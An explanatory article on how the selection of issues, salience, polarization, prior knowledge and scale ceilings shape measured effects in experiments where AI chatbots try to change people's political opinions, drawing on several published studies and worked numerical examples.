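# How the choice of issues shapes measured AI persuasiveness

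## What an issue does in a persuasion experiment

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, changes people's opinions. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a political or social statement, have the chatbot argue for or against it, and then ask again. University groups and the UK government's AI Security Institute run such experiments to find out, for instance, whether AI could sway voters or persuade people more effectively than human campaigners.

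An issue is the question on which a chatbot tries to change people's minds in an experiment, such as the minimum wage. Some authors call it a "topic", "claim" or "stimulus". The number of issues varies widely between experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used one, universal basic income, which is a regular government payment to everybody. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 707. Readers of these studies mostly remember a single figure for how persuasive the AI was, and that figure depends partly on which issues the researchers picked.

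### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a research team wants to know how persuasive a chatbot is, and tests it on the issue of food irradiation, which means exposing food to radiation to kill bacteria. The experiment and its numbers are invented.

The team first chooses a stance, which is the side of the issue the chatbot will argue for, worded as a statement people can agree or disagree with. In this example, the stance is "Shops should be free to sell irradiated food." Stances in real experiments are similar. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) includes "Illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition at state colleges."

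The team recruits 1,000 people, who rate their agreement with the stance from 0 (none at all) to 100 (complete). Their average rating is 50, which is the baseline agreement, or how far participants agree with the stance before any persuasion. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups of 500. People in the treatment group talk for ten minutes with the chatbot, which has instructions to argue for the stance. People in the control group talk with the same chatbot about travel. Afterwards everybody rates the stance again, and the average is 65 in the treatment group and 51 in the control group.

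The persuasive effect is the average agreement after the conversation in the treatment group minus the average in the control group, so 65 − 51 = 14 points. The treatment group's average rose by 15 points, from 50 to 65, but the control group's rose by one point without hearing any arguments about food. Answering the same question twice can shift a rating a little, and so can talking to a chatbot. The effect of talking to a chatbot was a concern in *DeliberationBench* (2026), where six of the twelve issues were about how people and chatbots interact. Any chat might have changed those answers, so the control group also talked to the AI, about travel. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the two groups differ on average only in the conversation they had, and the difference between their ratings measures the effect of the persuasive conversation.

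The first rating is not part of the subtraction, but researchers can use it to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise. Hackenburg and colleagues use the definition of the persuasive effect given here and make this adjustment.

The team's estimate of 14 points is subject to sampling error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the unadjusted difference is 2 × 25 / √1,000, or about 1.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 17. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval.

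Studies report effects in different units. "Points" in this example are positions on the 0–100 scale, so a 14-point effect does not mean that 14% of people switched sides. Velez and colleagues express one result in several ways. A single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and shifted a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

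### The same chatbot on three issues

The team now repeats the experiment on two more issues, with 1,000 new people for each. The chatbot and its instructions stay the same, apart from the stance.

| Issue | Stance | Baseline agreement | Control group afterwards | Treatment group afterwards | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food irradiation | Shops should be free to sell irradiated food | 50 | 51 | 65 | 14 |
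| Minimum wage | The minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour | 55 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| Hospital waiting times | Hospitals should publish their waiting times | 92 | 92 | 94 | 2 |

It is no longer clear what "the AI's persuasiveness" refers to. If the team had stopped after food irradiation, it would have published a figure of 14. Another team that happened to start with hospitals would have published 2 for the same chatbot. Neither team would have made a mistake, and sampling error is far too small to explain the difference.

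Real experiments show differences of this kind, though less clearly. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two issues and had the same four AI models argue on both. The conversations raised the share of people on the AI's side by about 20 percentage points on college tuition for illegal immigrants and by about 14 on the minimum wage. But the models argued for the tuition policy and against the wage increase, so the direction of argument may explain some of the difference. The basic-income experiment gives some support for this. Its open conversation moved people who had supported the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by only 0.22, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. It therefore helps to know which stance the AI took when a study reports "the effect on the minimum wage".

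The issue also affects how far one persuader outperforms another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders on ten UK policy stances. The AI did better on all ten, but its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Part of that range is noise, because the highest and lowest of ten imprecise estimates will usually lie further apart than the highest and lowest true values.

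### Effects on these issues and effects in general

Apart from sampling error, the table fully shows how much the chatbot changed opinions on food irradiation, the minimum wage and hospital waiting times. For some purposes that is enough. A campaign in a referendum on the minimum wage, for example, needs only the result for that issue.

Most people who ask about AI persuasion want to know what would happen on political issues in general, including the ones nobody tested. Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, illustrate the difficulty with an older research question, whether the US Supreme Court can move public opinion. An experiment can only test whether the Court can move opinion on a particular issue, such as affirmative action. Rainey and Clifford describe the usual solution as picking one experiment and hoping that the choice doesn't matter.

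To do better than hoping, one has to say exactly what "in general" means. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, supply definitions that carry over directly to AI persuasion. Number the issues and let j stand for any one of them. Write y for a person's agreement with the stance after the conversation, and let T be 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for people in the control group. The persuasive effect on issue j is then

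δ_j = (average of y on issue j when T = 1) − (average of y on issue j when T = 0).

This is the true effect, the one an experiment with unlimited participants would find. An actual experiment gives an estimate of it.

Next comes a population of issues, a defined collection over which someone wants to generalize, such as every policy question that national pollsters asked last year. If it holds J issues, the typical effect is the plain average of their effects:

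δ̄ = (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_J) / J.

Each issue departs from that average by some amount, ψ_j = δ_j − δ̄. The between-issue spread, written σ_ψ, is the standard deviation of the true effects across issues:

σ_ψ = √[(ψ_1² + ψ_2² + … + ψ_J²) / J].

If the three invented issues were the entire population and the table showed the true effects, the typical effect would be (14 + 8 + 2) / 3 = 8 points. The three effects differ from this by +6, 0 and −6 points, so the between-issue spread would be √(72 / 3), or about 4.9 points.

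The spread of effects across issues matters as much as the average. Suppose a second chatbot moves opinion by exactly 8 points on all three issues. Its average effect is the same as the first chatbot's, so the two would look equally persuasive in a headline. But its spread is zero, so anyone who knows its effect on one issue knows its effect on the others. Someone who made the same inference about the first chatbot could be badly wrong.

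The typical effect and the spread both depend on the population of issues. Suppose the team drops hospital waiting times because it only cares about issues on which people disagree. The typical effect rises from 8 to 11 points and the spread falls from 4.9 to 3, although the chatbot has not changed. The plain average also gives every issue the same weight, so an obscure question about food labels counts as much as immigration. That is reasonable, but a reader worried about elections might prefer a different weighting.

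In practice, researchers test only some of the issues in the population and estimate both numbers from those, often with a "random effects" model, which treats the issues as random draws.

### How the choice of issues gets into the result

The choice of issues affects measured persuasiveness through people's existing opinions, the room those opinions have to move on the response scale, and the small number of issues used.

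Participants have firmer existing opinions on some issues than on others. Few people have given food irradiation much thought, which is roughly why the political scientist Cindy Kam picked it for a 2005 study of party loyalty, according to Clifford and Rainey. By contrast, many participants will have heard the main arguments about the minimum wage years before a chatbot repeats them. An argument should persuade more when it is new and people are less invested in their answer, and the invented results fit that expectation. Velez and colleagues also relied on it when they chose basic income, an issue with low salience and some appeal in both US parties, to give persuasion a good chance of working.

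Salience is how much public attention an issue gets. It can be roughly measured by the share of people who name the issue when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 10% of Americans named immigration in September 2026 and 1% named wage issues. This measure can miss issues that are in the news every day but that few people name as the most important problem.

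A polarized issue is one on which opinion divides sharply, usually along party lines. Climate change is an example in the United States, where people on the right are much more likely to doubt or reject it. A polarized issue isn't always salient. In the same month, only 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem. Baseline agreement doesn't show whether an issue is polarized, because it is an average. The chatbot faces a very different task when a thousand people all answer close to 50 than when 500 answer 5 and 500 answer 95, but the average could be 50 in both cases.

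The choice of issue also limits how far attitudes can move on the scale. On hospital waiting times, the control group ended at 92 out of 100, so the chatbot could have gained at most 8 points. The 2 points it did gain may reflect weak arguments or a ceiling effect, in which measured change shrinks because people are already near the top of the scale (near the bottom, it is called a floor effect). Hackenburg and colleagues tried to avoid ceiling and floor effects in the first part of their 707-issue study by choosing ten stances with moderate public support.

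With only three issues, each one makes up a third of the average. If the team had drawn another 14-point issue in place of hospital waiting times, its average would have been 12 points instead of 8. In an experiment with 300 issues, the same swap would have moved the average by 0.04 points. Recruiting ten thousand people per issue would measure the three effects very precisely but would not show the effect on a fourth issue. Clifford and Rainey point out that the standard error from a one-issue experiment covers the chance error from assigning people to groups but leaves out the error from picking an unrepresentative issue.

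## Do people move more on unfamiliar issues than on polarized ones?

In the invented experiment, the chatbot moved opinion by 14 points on food irradiation and by 8 on the much more familiar minimum wage. Many researchers expect real experiments to show the same pattern, and some choose their issues with that in mind, as Velez and colleagues did with basic income. The AI company Anthropic picked less polarized issues for its own persuasion test.

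The expectation that people move more on unfamiliar issues than on polarized ones is partly right. Arguments probably persuade people less when they already know a lot, and on polarized issues a party label can matter more than the argument. But nobody has yet shown that low salience alone makes people easier to persuade.

### How prior knowledge limits movement

The usual explanation comes from Bayesian updating, a rule for combining an existing belief with new evidence. Suppose a person's opinion stands at m on the 0–100 scale, and the chatbot's arguments, taken alone, would justify a position of s. Precision measures how certain each of these is (formally, it is one divided by the variance). With p for the precision of the prior opinion and q for the precision of the message, the new opinion is an average of the two positions, weighted by precision:

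new opinion = (p × m + q × s) / (p + q).

Subtracting m gives the distance the person moves:

movement = [q / (p + q)] × (s − m).

The part in square brackets is the share of the gap between m and s that the person moves. This share is a half if the prior and the message are equally precise, and 1 / (4 + 1), or a fifth, if the prior is four times as precise. Someone who starts at 50 and hears arguments pointing to 80 would move 15 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

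People may also have heard the arguments before the experiment. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call this pretreatment. Suppose the person at 50 hears several arguments in a row, each pointing to 80 and each as precise as the original opinion. The first moves the person 15 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.5. The effect shrinks because the person is already closer to 80 and gives each new argument less weight. A researcher who tests only the fourth argument will measure a tenth of the effect of the first. If the fourth argument only repeats an earlier one, it adds no evidence and should have no effect.

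People have usually heard both sides of contested issues. Someone who has heard two arguments pointing to 80 and two pointing to 20 is still at 50, but their prior is five times as precise as it was before they heard them. The next argument for 80 moves them 5 points, instead of the 15 it would have moved them at the start. So someone who gives a rating of 50 before the conversation may have never considered the issue or may have considered it at length, and these two people should respond very differently.

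Party cues, meaning information about which party supports a position, affect q, the precision a voter assigns to an argument. A voter may treat an argument from their own party as precise and give one from the opposing party a q close to zero, so that it barely changes their view. The formula can also account for a voter moving against a policy after hearing an argument for it, if they take the other party's support as evidence against the policy.

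The model is idealized, since "the minimum wage should rise" is not a quantity that people estimate from data, and nobody can observe p or q directly. It is still useful because it separates how firmly people hold their opinions from how far those opinions are from the message, and studies often conflate the two.

### Five properties that studies often mix

Familiarity and polarization are different properties of an issue. At least five properties could affect persuasion, and they often vary together.

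| Property | Meaning | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How much public attention the issue gets | Share of people who call it the country's most important problem |
| Polarization | How sharply opinion divides | Gap in agreement between supporters of the two parties |
| Familiarity | How much a person already knows about the issue and the arguments | Knowledge questions, or people's own ratings |
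| Attitude strength | How firmly a person holds an opinion | Stated certainty, or distance from the neutral answer |
| Personal importance | How much a person cares about the issue | Asking people to pick the issue that matters most to them |

Salience and polarization describe the public as a whole, while the other three describe individuals. A beekeeper may know and care a lot about a pesticide rule that almost nobody else has heard of. An issue can also be both polarized and poorly understood. In a 2012 US survey, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on "cap and trade", a system in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Yet 30% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans answered "don't know".

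Of the five, attitude strength is closest to the p in the formula. Familiarity usually makes attitudes stronger. Salience is less directly related to p. Public attention exposes people to arguments, some people absorb them, and their opinions then become firmer. Any of these steps can fail, so many people may still have weak opinions on a salient issue.

### AI conversations about three elections and a ballot measure

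Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, and a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

In the elections, participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that backed one of the candidates, chosen at random, and rated the candidates again. In Massachusetts, participants rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100, and this rating determined which AIs they might talk to. Those between 20 and 80 talked to an AI that argued for either a yes or a no vote. Strong opponents talked to either the AI arguing for yes or a control AI, and strong supporters talked to either the AI arguing for no or a control AI.

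| Contest | Participants | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Two opposed AIs | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | Two opposed AIs | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | Two opposed AIs | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, started between 20 and 80 | 193 | Two opposed AIs | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
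| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | Yes AI against control AI | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | No AI against control AI | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The Canadian and Polish figures cover only participants who talked to an AI with standard instructions. Others in those experiments talked to a restricted version, such as one that had to avoid facts.

One could read the first four rows as a scale of familiarity, with Donald Trump at one end and psychedelics at the other. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues suggest familiarity as a possible explanation for the US result, because Americans had already received more information about Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, than Canadians and Poles had about their candidates. They also offer two explanations unrelated to familiarity. The US race had only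 two main parties, and the US chatbot may have sent a mixed message because it had instructions both to win over its candidate's opponents and to discourage them from voting.

The conversations also covered different topics. Everyone in the Canadian and Polish experiments discussed policy, but about half of the Americans discussed the candidates' personal qualities. Policy conversations persuaded Americans more. Lin and colleagues' regression implies a gap between the two AIs of about 3.8 points in those conversations and 1.9 in conversations about personality. The fairer comparison is therefore between 3.8 points in the United States and 10.0 in Canada, which is still a large difference.

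Low salience is a poor explanation for that difference, because Lin and colleagues chose Canada and Poland partly for their high-salience national elections. If earlier exposure made the US effect smaller, the reason was probably how much voters already knew about the particular candidates. By 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump as a politician for nine years, whereas Mark Carney became leader of Canada's Liberal Party seven weeks before the Canadian election.

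The Massachusetts result is even harder to compare with the US one, because choosing a candidate and judging a policy are different outcomes. A candidate stands for many policies and usually for a party. Suppose a chatbot improves a voter's opinion of a candidate's health policy by 20 points, and health policy makes up a tenth of the voter's overall judgment. The voter's preference for the candidate moves by only 2 points. A ballot measure concerns one policy, so the same improvement would move the voter's support by the full 20 points. The gap between 2.9 and 22.7 could arise even if people held their views on health care and psychedelics equally firmly.

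The 22.7-point figure also covers only people who started in the middle of the scale, whereas the US figure covers everyone, including the many Americans who started at 0 or 100. Both figures are gaps between the effects of two AIs arguing for opposite sides. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, the effect of each against a control group would be about half the gap, or roughly 1.4 points in the US election and 11 among the middle group in Massachusetts.

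The issues also differed in personal importance. In the policy conversations about elections, participants picked the policy that mattered most to them, while in Massachusetts everyone discussed psychedelics. Lin and colleagues had expected an important policy to produce the largest effects. In the peer-review file, they acknowledged that people might "already be largely saturated with information about their most important topic" and suggested assigning policies at random in future experiments.

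Two smaller findings fit the idea that knowledge limits persuasion. In exploratory analyses, people who were more involved in politics tended to move less. In the middle group in Massachusetts, the difference between the yes and no AIs was 8.9 points on legalizing drugs in general but only 2.6 on legalizing cannabis, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Massachusetts voters legalized recreational cannabis in 2016, so they'd had years to form an opinion. But the chatbot was arguing about psychedelics, and people may have seen no reason to change their minds about cannabis.

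### Opinion strength and familiarity in other AI experiments

The Lin experiments compare political contests that differ in many ways. In a single experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly assigned people to issues with low, medium or high opinion strength.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the issues were sorted. Twenty people in the United States rated each of the initial 60 issues from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An issue's strength score was the average distance of those ratings from the neutral answer, 3. Its unanimity score was the difference between the number of people who agreed and the number who disagreed. The strength score alone cannot distinguish a sharply divided group from one in full agreement. If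 ten raters answer 1 and ten answer 5, strength is 2 and unanimity is 0. If all twenty answer 5, strength is still 2 but unanimity is 20.

The researchers therefore dropped the 10 issues with the most agreement and then the 20 that raters found hardest to debate. They divided the remaining 30 by strength into three groups of 10. Whether to keep the penny in circulation was a low-strength issue, animal research was medium, and the use of race in college admissions was high.

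The experiment had 900 participants and 600 debates. Each participant argued one side of an issue against either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Across all issues, participants who debated GPT-4 when it had these details had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a human without them. This advantage was statistically significant for low- and medium-strength issues but not for high-strength ones, where it was 64% (95% interval −15% to +216%).

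That is weak evidence that AI is less persuasive on issues where people hold strong opinions. The estimate for high-strength issues is close to the overall one, and its interval is so wide that the true advantage could easily be larger than 81%. An effect can lose significance simply because it is estimated from a third of the participants, which makes the estimate less precise. The 64% also measures GPT-4's advantage over human debaters, not how far participants moved. If strong opinions made GPT-4 and the humans less persuasive by the same proportion, that advantage would not change, even though participants moved much less.

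Salvi and colleagues wanted issues that every participant could easily understand and quickly think of reasons for and against. They excluded the Senate filibuster, for instance, as too technical. These rules make sense for a debate, but they remove the unfamiliar issues on which the Bayesian account predicts the largest effects. The study also randomly assigned participants, but not issues, to the three strength groups, so the issues differ in other ways too. College admissions and pennies, for example, differ in salience, party ties and how many people they affect.

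Another approach is to compare people who know more about an issue with people who know less about it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,004 participants mock search results on one of four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, one that emphasized harms, or no summary. On average, the benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.38 points on the study's rating scale, and the harm summaries lowered them by 0.40.

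The benefit summaries had less effect on people who were more familiar with the issue, as the Bayesian account predicts. Each extra point of familiarity reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, about half the average effect. But the effect of harm summaries on attitudes had no clear relationship with familiarity, and their effect on what people intended to do was, if anything, larger among those who knew the issue better.

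The distance between people's existing views and the message could explain the mismatch. If people who know a health product well also tend to like it, their views are already close to a message about its benefits and far from one about its harms. The benefit summary would then move them less, both because their opinions are firmer and because they are already close to the message. With the harm summary, firmer opinions would reduce movement while the greater distance would increase it, and the two effects could cancel out. Xu and colleagues did not assign familiarity at random, so their results can't show whether this happened.

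*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim, Tappin and Tsakiris, 2025) tested messages about polarized US issues, written by GPT-4 and by human persuasion experts, on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts', and more persuasive on some issues. Telling the model to write as a Democrat or a Republican did not make its messages significantly more persuasive overall. Because every issue was polarized, the experiment can't show whether unfamiliar issues would have produced larger effects.

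### Party labels and voters' knowledge of candidates

Research on persuasion by people offers a cleaner comparison between polarized and unpolarized issues. Guisinger and Saunders (2017), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments with the same design in one 2012 US survey. The issues were all international, from military intervention in Syria to China's currency policy. The control group read a short description of each issue. Three other groups also read the same expert view, attributed to experts in general, to Democratic experts or to Republican experts. On most issues, about 1,750 people who identified with or leaned towards a party responded.

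Guisinger and Saunders used the control group to measure polarization (the gap between Democrats and Republicans) and the share of people who did not already agree with the experts. On four issues, that share was above 80% and the parties were fairly close. Almost every version of the message worked on these issues, including messages from the other party's experts. On China's currency, for example, the experts favored the existing policy of not retaliating. All three messages cut the odds of rejecting that view rather than accepting it by 68% to 82% among both Democrats and Republicans.

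The results for cap and trade were very different. In the control group, 59% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported the policy, as the experts did. Telling people that experts supported it had no clear effect on either party. Attributing that support to Republican experts halved the odds that Republicans would oppose cap and trade rather than support it, but nearly tripled those odds among Democrats. The information was otherwise identical, so Democrats were evidently reacting to the party label. On airstrikes against Iran's nuclear program, the other highly polarized issue, the message without a party label also had no clear effect.

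These experiments also help separate the effects of polarization from those of unfamiliarity. On the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, 75% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the control group said "don't know". On China's currency, most people in both parties had an opinion, and it was the opposite of the experts'. Messages moved people on both issues. Having an opinion apparently did little to prevent persuasion when that opinion was not tied to a party.

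The less polarized issues also left more people to convince, which complicates the comparison. On cap and trade and Iran, just under 60% of the control group did not already agree with the experts, compared with over 80% on the four less polarized issues. But that still left many people to convince, and having fewer of them does not explain why Democrats moved away from a view that most of them had supported. The more serious limitation is that only two of the nine issues were highly polarized.

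Voters may know one candidate in an election much better than the other, so comparing messages about the two can vary familiarity while holding salience and polarization roughly constant. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) compared messages about Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the 2020 US presidential race. Voters knew less about Biden, and information about him changed more votes than information about Trump. The candidates also differed in other ways, and Trump inspires unusually strong feelings. Still, this result is better evidence for the role of familiarity than a comparison between a presidential race and a ballot measure, because the voters, the election and the outcome measured were the same.

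### The case that people move by similar amounts

The political scientist Alexander Coppock is a prominent skeptic of the idea that some people are much harder to persuade than others. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he reanalyzed a large collection of survey experiments on political issues. He found that information usually moves people slightly toward the position it supports, and by similar amounts whether they are Democrats or Republicans and whether they initially agree or disagree. Because both sides move in the same direction, they stay about as far apart as before.

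In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign and found small effects almost everywhere. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

These findings give good reason to doubt that strong partisans are immune to arguments, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that people move more on some issues than on others. Parallel movement means that different groups respond similarly to the same message about the same issue. Democrats and Republicans could both move 2 points on immigration and 12 on food irradiation, and Coppock's pattern would hold on both issues. The advertising experiments all concerned one very prominent presidential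 campaign, so they covered few unfamiliar subjects, where effects might have been larger.

The Bayesian formula even allows people with very different opinions to move in parallel. Suppose an argument points to 80. One person starts at 60, with a prior as precise as the argument, and moves half of the 20-point gap. Another starts at 30, with a prior four times as precise as the argument, and moves a fifth of the 50-point gap. Both move 10 points, although the second person holds a much firmer opinion.

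Large AI effects on contested issues are a stronger objection. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI models shifted opinion more on college tuition for illegal immigrants than on the minimum wage, and neither issue is obscure. According to Vargiu and Nai, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive AI setup in the study with 707 issues could move people by 16 points on average and by 26 points if they initially disagreed. The 26-point estimate fits the Bayesian formula, since people who disagree have further to move, but it conflicts with the idea that they ignore arguments.

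These results are also in some tension with Guisinger and Saunders' nine experiments, in which unattributed experts had no clear effect on polarized issues. A chatbot with no party label resembles those experts, yet chatbots do change minds on such issues. The likely reason is that the survey participants read only a brief statement of what experts thought, while a chatbot can spend several minutes giving facts and answering objections. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian and Polish experiments, telling the AI not to use facts and evidence cut the gap between participants who talked to opposing AIs from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. Polarization may weaken a bare endorsement much more than it weakens a detailed argument.

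### Whether low salience is the cause

None of these experiments made the same issue more salient to some participants than to others and then measured how far an AI moved each group. Any other difference between obscure and prominent issues could therefore explain the difference in how far people moved. Velez and colleagues, for example, had no high-salience issue to compare with basic income.

One referee of the Lin study summarized its results in the peer-review file as "larger effects on lower-salience topics". That summary fits the results for psychedelics and the US presidency well enough, but not those for the Canadian and Polish elections, which dominated the news in their countries and still produced gaps of about 10 points.

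A study that covers only a handful of issues cannot separate the effect of salience from those of polarization, familiarity, attitude strength and personal importance, no matter how many participants it has. The Lin study, for example, included more than 6,000 people but only one ballot measure.

Researchers have come closer to testing the effect of polarization directly. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) told some participants that the parties were far apart on an issue, either oil drilling or immigration, and told others that the parties were fairly close. People moved towards the side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, but followed their own party when the parties seemed far apart, even if its argument was weaker. Because participants read about the same issues and differed only in what they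 learned about the parties, this is good evidence that perceived polarization itself makes arguments matter less.

A similar experiment could test earlier exposure. Researchers could send half the participants the main arguments for and against food irradiation a week in advance, then have everyone talk to the same chatbot. If the people who had read the arguments moved less, earlier exposure would be the cause, since the issue and the chatbot were the same for everyone. To test salience separately, another group could read news stories that treated food irradiation as a major public controversy but left out the arguments.

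## How extreme starting opinions limit measured change

The invented chatbot gained only 2 points on hospital waiting times, where the control group ended at 92 out of 100. Two possible explanations would produce the same ratings. Some participants may have become keener on publishing waiting times but had already answered 100, so they couldn't go higher. Others may have agreed with the chatbot from the start, which left it nothing to persuade them of.

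A ceiling effect occurs when someone's agreement grows but the scale has no higher number to record it. This is a fault of the questionnaire, and a better question would reveal the change. If people already agree completely, there is no change for any question to reveal, so this is not a ceiling effect. A campaign that plans to send a chatbot to everybody should include these people in its average, since real audiences include supporters. But it should not accept a figure that is low only because the scale stopped at 100.

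Effects can also be small without a ceiling or complete agreement. In the Bayesian formula, people move only part of the way towards the message, so someone who starts at 90 and hears arguments pointing to 95 moves less than 5 points.

A simple way to check how much persuasion the top of the scale could have hidden is to calculate the share of the control group that gave the highest answer. If 2% did, it can't have hidden much. If 60% did, it may have hidden a lot, or those people may have had nothing left to be persuaded of, and the ratings alone can't be used to tell which.

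### How much change the end of a scale hides

Suppose opinions on an issue follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the questionnaire accepts only answers from 0 to 100. People whose opinion is above 100 answer 100. Someone with an opinion of 110 would have to become 10 points less favorable before their answer began to fall.

Let μ be the average opinion, σ the standard deviation, and z = (100 − μ) / σ the distance from the average to the top of the scale in standard deviations. The top of the scale then lowers the average rating by

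σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))],

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of people at or beyond the top. The bottom of the scale raises the average in the same way, though by almost nothing in these examples. The table shows what happens when a chatbot raises everybody's opinion by 10 points.

| True average, before and after | Average rating, before and after | Measured change | People answering 100, before and after |
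|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 60 | 50.0 and 59.8 | 9.8 | 1% and 2% |
| 70 and 80 | 69.4 and 78.3 | 8.9 | 7% and 16% |
| 85 and 95 | 82.4 and 89.3 | 6.9 | 23% and 40% |

Only people whose ratings are below 100 can raise the average rating. As the true average rises from 85 to 95, the share of people below 100 falls from 77% to 60%. That share averages 69% over the shift, so the measured average rises by 6.9 points instead of 10.

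The loss is small until baseline agreement is high, and even then it may not explain a small effect. On hospital waiting times, the average ratings were 92 in the control group and 94 in the treatment group. Under the same assumptions, these correspond to true averages of about 100 and 104. The true effect would be a little over 4 points, about double the measured one but only half the effect on the minimum wage.

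Ceilings also shrink the measured differences between persuaders. Suppose one chatbot truly moves opinion by 10 points and another by 5. The measured gap between them is 4.9 points if the average opinion starts at 50, but 3.2 if it starts at 85.

A yes/no question loses change for another reason: it registers only the people who cross from one side to the other. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a shift of d standard deviations turns an old share of supporters into

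new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + d),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position on the normal curve. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations raises support from 50% to 62%, a gain of 12 percentage points. Starting from 90%, the same shift raises support to 94%, a gain of only 4. Most people were already on the yes side, and few of the others were close enough to the line to cross it. For a referendum, those 4 points are the right answer, because a supporter who becomes more enthusiastic still has one vote.

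The normal curve is only a rough guide to real answers. It implies that a shift of 0.36 standard deviations can add at most 14 percentage points to the share of people past a cutoff. But when Velez and colleagues tested an open conversation about basic income, their three-question index moved by 0.36 standard deviations and a hypothetical vote moved by 21 points. The vote came from only one of the three questions, and answers on a five-point scale can cluster just short of the cutoff.

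### How far people who already agree can still move

In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who disagreed with the stance at the start. If half the participants had initially disagreed (a hypothetical share), the other half would have moved by an average of only 3.6 points.

A ceiling alone is unlikely to produce that split. If everyone truly moved by 15 points, and the people who didn't disagree started out evenly spread between 50 and 100, only those above 85 would run out of room. The group's measured effect would still be almost 13 points. For a ceiling to reduce it to 3.6, most of them would have to start very close to 100. That could happen on some issues, because the analysis left out the ten issues that the researchers had chosen for moderate public support.

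Distance from the message explains the split more easily. Suppose opponents start at 25, supporters start at 75, and the chatbot's arguments point to 85. If everyone moves a quarter of the way to 85, opponents gain 15 points and supporters gain 2.5, although no supporter is near the end of the scale. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the 15.2-point figure could arise even if opponents were no more open-minded than supporters and supporters had not hit a ceiling.

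Baseline agreement also changes comparisons between persuaders. In experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. They acknowledge that this gap may partly reflect less room for change among people who already agreed. Knowledge of the issue made less difference, with a lead of 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. A study that used only popular stances would therefore have found a much smaller AI advantage with the same chatbots and human persuaders.

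People who already strongly support a cause have little room to move on an opinion scale, but they may not yet have acted on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked frontier AI models to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as protecting trees and changing the voting system. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, and could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject.

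Across two experiments with 17,950 responses, the persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. In exploratory analyses, the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and raised signing mainly among prior supporters. The researchers concluded from a robustness check that ceilings in the measurement did not account for this difference between attitudes and signing, although prior supporters in the first experiment had answered 6 or 7 and so could rise by one step at most.

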